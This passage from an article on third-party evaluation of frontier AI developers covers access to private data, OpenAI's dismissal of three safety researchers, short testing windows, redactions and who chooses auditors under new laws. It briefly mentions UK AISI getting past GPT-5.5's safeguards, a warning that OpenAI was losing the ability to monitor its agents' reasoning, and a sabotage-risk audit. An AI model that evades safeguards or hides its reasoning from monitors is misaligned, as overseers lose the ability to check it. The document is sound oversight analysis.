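Third parties supplied much of the information that developers had left out on bias and sensitive content, which they can study by using the model. But only 8% of developers' release reports covered labour conditions, and third parties had published almost nothing on the subject. Testing a finished model cannot show who labelled its training data or how much electricity the training used. To find out, an evaluator needs the company's records or a law that makes the company publish them.

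Deeper access can also change what an evaluator concludes. In November 2026, METR reported on how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR had received test scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

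In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that someone looking only at public models could have attributed the change to a single jump with Claude Mythos, but that the scores of unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. He also notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. That METR changed its mind after seeing private data is good evidence that the data mattered, although this is one case with a wide margin of error, and the data came from Anthropic.

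METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report was among the first audits at level one of the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, who recommend level two as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level two would require more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and an assessment of the whole company instead of a single system. OpenAI's embedded assessors get the kind of material level two requires, but each has a narrow task.

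### Contact with employees, and three dismissals

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that interviews help evaluators find their blind spots, and she criticised OpenAI for giving none of the assessors access to Slack, where its staff discuss their work. Apollo can talk to employees OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI says assessors can ask to speak to more employees.

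OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers made these restrictions more contentious. The company said on 1 October 2026 that it had parted ways with them. Citing the Wall Street Journal, the Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* names them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), all three worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face intrusion.

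OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, which it called a significant breach of trust. According to Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, OpenAI also says that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation and that it fired nobody for raising safety concerns.

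The three researchers OpenAI fired dispute its account. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believes OpenAI actually fired him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said he was told he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. Wang warned that the remaining staff would take the dismissals as a threat.

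The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI has not published its investigation, and the researchers can't rebut the allegations because they say they never received the details. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks secrets to an evaluator, but it can also use confidentiality as a pretext for dismissal.

Whoever is right, evaluators will hear less from the people who know most if employees are widely afraid to talk to outsiders, even where a contract permits the conversation. Balesni described former colleagues who were afraid to speak and feared that the company would search their phones for messages to outsiders. Balesni and Korbak also worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI signed an agreement with METR six weeks later, though it was narrower than METR had wanted.

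### Time before release

The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group of evaluators, has written a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for an evaluation. Evaluators who adopt it answer a list of questions about their conflicts of interest and the conditions they worked under. According to the standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, used the standard to disclose the terms of its GPT-6 Astra evaluation. OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days before release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit that schedule but then received four days, a fifth of the time in the standard. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another group that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

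Short deadlines do the most harm in tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model can look safer than it is when evaluators have too little time to elicit what it can do.

Extra time can change the findings, as it did when METR and Redwood returned to OpenAI while investigating the Hugging Face intrusion. Mother Jones reported that they had only six days on site, including the return visits.

A tight schedule can also keep outside evaluators from testing a system again. UK AISI found a way around GPT-5.5's safeguards, but Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the institute could not properly test the final configuration. The public therefore had only OpenAI's word that the final version worked.

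### The right to publish

Developers have legitimate reasons to read a report before publication. It may contain trade secrets, or describe a weakness that attackers could exploit before the company has fixed it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, released in September, include time to fix problems before findings are published.

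Apollo's contract lets OpenAI request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the omissions affect its conclusions.

A stricter rule applies to what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. Apollo can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo would have to find the gap in the logs or get OpenAI to attest to it. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. This protects OpenAI from rumours and still gives readers a warning, which is more useful the more precisely Apollo can describe what OpenAI refused to confirm.

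Redactions can remove evidence that a reader needs. METR stated in its November report on Anthropic that some of the findings that most informed its conclusions about risk were missing. In its May report on four companies, METR had assured readers that nothing important was withheld apart from the redactions it mentioned. McCandlish accepted that the cuts made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

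That is a reasonable argument for keeping the details from the public, but a weaker one for keeping them from a second evaluator bound to secrecy. Brundage and colleagues similarly propose publishing a redacted version and giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, a regulator.

The right to publish matters most when the result is bad. If a developer can stop publication, readers can learn little from an absence of bad reports. If both sides agree by contract, before the work begins, that the results will be published, as Epoch and xAI did for Grok 4, readers can give more weight to a good result.

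### Repeat checks by a second party

In Gujarat, engineering colleges repeated a fifth of the assigned auditors' readings. AI evaluation has no comparable routine for repeating part of an evaluator's work. The four assessors at OpenAI study related questions with different methods and material, so their agreement would not show that any one of them had done its work correctly. Under AEF-1, readers learn how much time and access an evaluator had, which helps them judge how far to trust the result, but they can't learn from this about mistakes the evaluator hasn't noticed.

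Brundage and colleagues want a body to oversee auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises firms that audit American companies. The new body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want developers, insurers and philanthropists to fund independent studies of audit quality. Neither proposal specifies repeating a random sample of tests, the part of the Gujarat reform that exposed inaccurate readings.

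New York City's experience with hiring algorithms suggests that the public supervisor needs checking as well. Since 2023 the city has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The employer hires the auditor. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported on how the city enforced the law. The comptroller's staff re-examined companies that the city's consumer protection agency had reviewed and found many more apparent violations than the agency had. They checked whether employers had followed the law but did not repeat the bias tests, so the accuracy of those audits remains unknown.

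### Who picks the auditor under the new laws

Several governments have begun to write outside evaluation into law, and most of them leave the choice of evaluator to the developer.

| Measure | What it does | Who picks the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires compliance audits of large developers from 2028 | The developer |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate verification organisations, whose use is optional | The developer, if it wants one |
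| California AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors | The client |
| FRONTIER Act (federal bill) | Would give verification organisations a role in federal law | Not settled while the bill is pending |
| EU code of practice | Commits signatories to give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time | The developer |

The Illinois law, signed on 6 July 2026, goes furthest in making audits compulsory. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million will have to commission independent audits and publish summaries. They can still look for a lenient auditor. The EU's code binds only its signatories, and NPR describes outside evaluation under the EU's AI Act as a recommendation.

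The verification organisations in the California and federal measures come from a proposal by Fathom, a non-profit that also helped draft the FRONTIER Act. Under that proposal, the government would license private bodies to test whether companies meet safety criteria. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, argues that without government oversight, evaluators could come to depend on large developers for revenue and start approving everything. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the California bills, OpenAI on the day the governor signed them.

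Licensing can keep out incompetent evaluators, and the threat of losing a licence may deter dishonest ones, but evaluators would still want to be hired again. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors held certificates, and many still filed false readings. Governments that license evaluators could also assign them to companies, since they would already have a list of qualified bodies.

### Objections to assignment by an authority

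The shortage of expertise is the most serious difficulty. Freedman estimates that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide, and METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the right skills will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers. Strict rules against such ties could leave too few evaluators. Assigning evaluators by lottery might send a biology specialist to investigate hacking.

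An authority could reduce this problem by drawing evaluators from a separate pool for each specialism. The new auditors in Italian towns did well despite having less local knowledge, but municipal accounts follow common rules, while every AI developer has its own internal systems. Longer assignments would give evaluators time to learn those systems, but would also give personal ties time to form, so the authority would still need to rotate evaluators eventually.

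Security is another objection. An embedded evaluator may see a model's parameters or research methods worth billions of dollars, and a company may reasonably hesitate to open its systems to someone it did not choose. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors and security testers under strict controls. They suggest letting only some members of a team see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises. The company could also object to a particular evaluator, but it would have to state a reason, such as work for a competitor, because unlimited vetoes would let it choose its own evaluator.

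Assignment could also delay releases, since an authority has to find an available evaluator, agree on access and settle disputes. The authority could avoid much of this delay by assigning evaluators to companies instead of to individual models, so that an evaluator can prepare before a model is finished. Testing for the 20 days in AEF-1 would still take longer than the four days SecureBio received, but a more thorough evaluation needs more time whoever chooses the evaluator.

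Finally, the authority may have interests of its own. The US government's evaluation of DeepSeek's models served its aim of promoting American AI, and a government that picks the evaluators could favour domestic companies or punish critics. Brundage and colleagues prefer mainly private auditors under public supervision, partly because governments struggle to keep technical staff and partly to avoid concentrating power over AI in one institution. A public lottery among licensed private evaluators fits that preference fairly well, because officials would decide who is qualified but not who examines which company.
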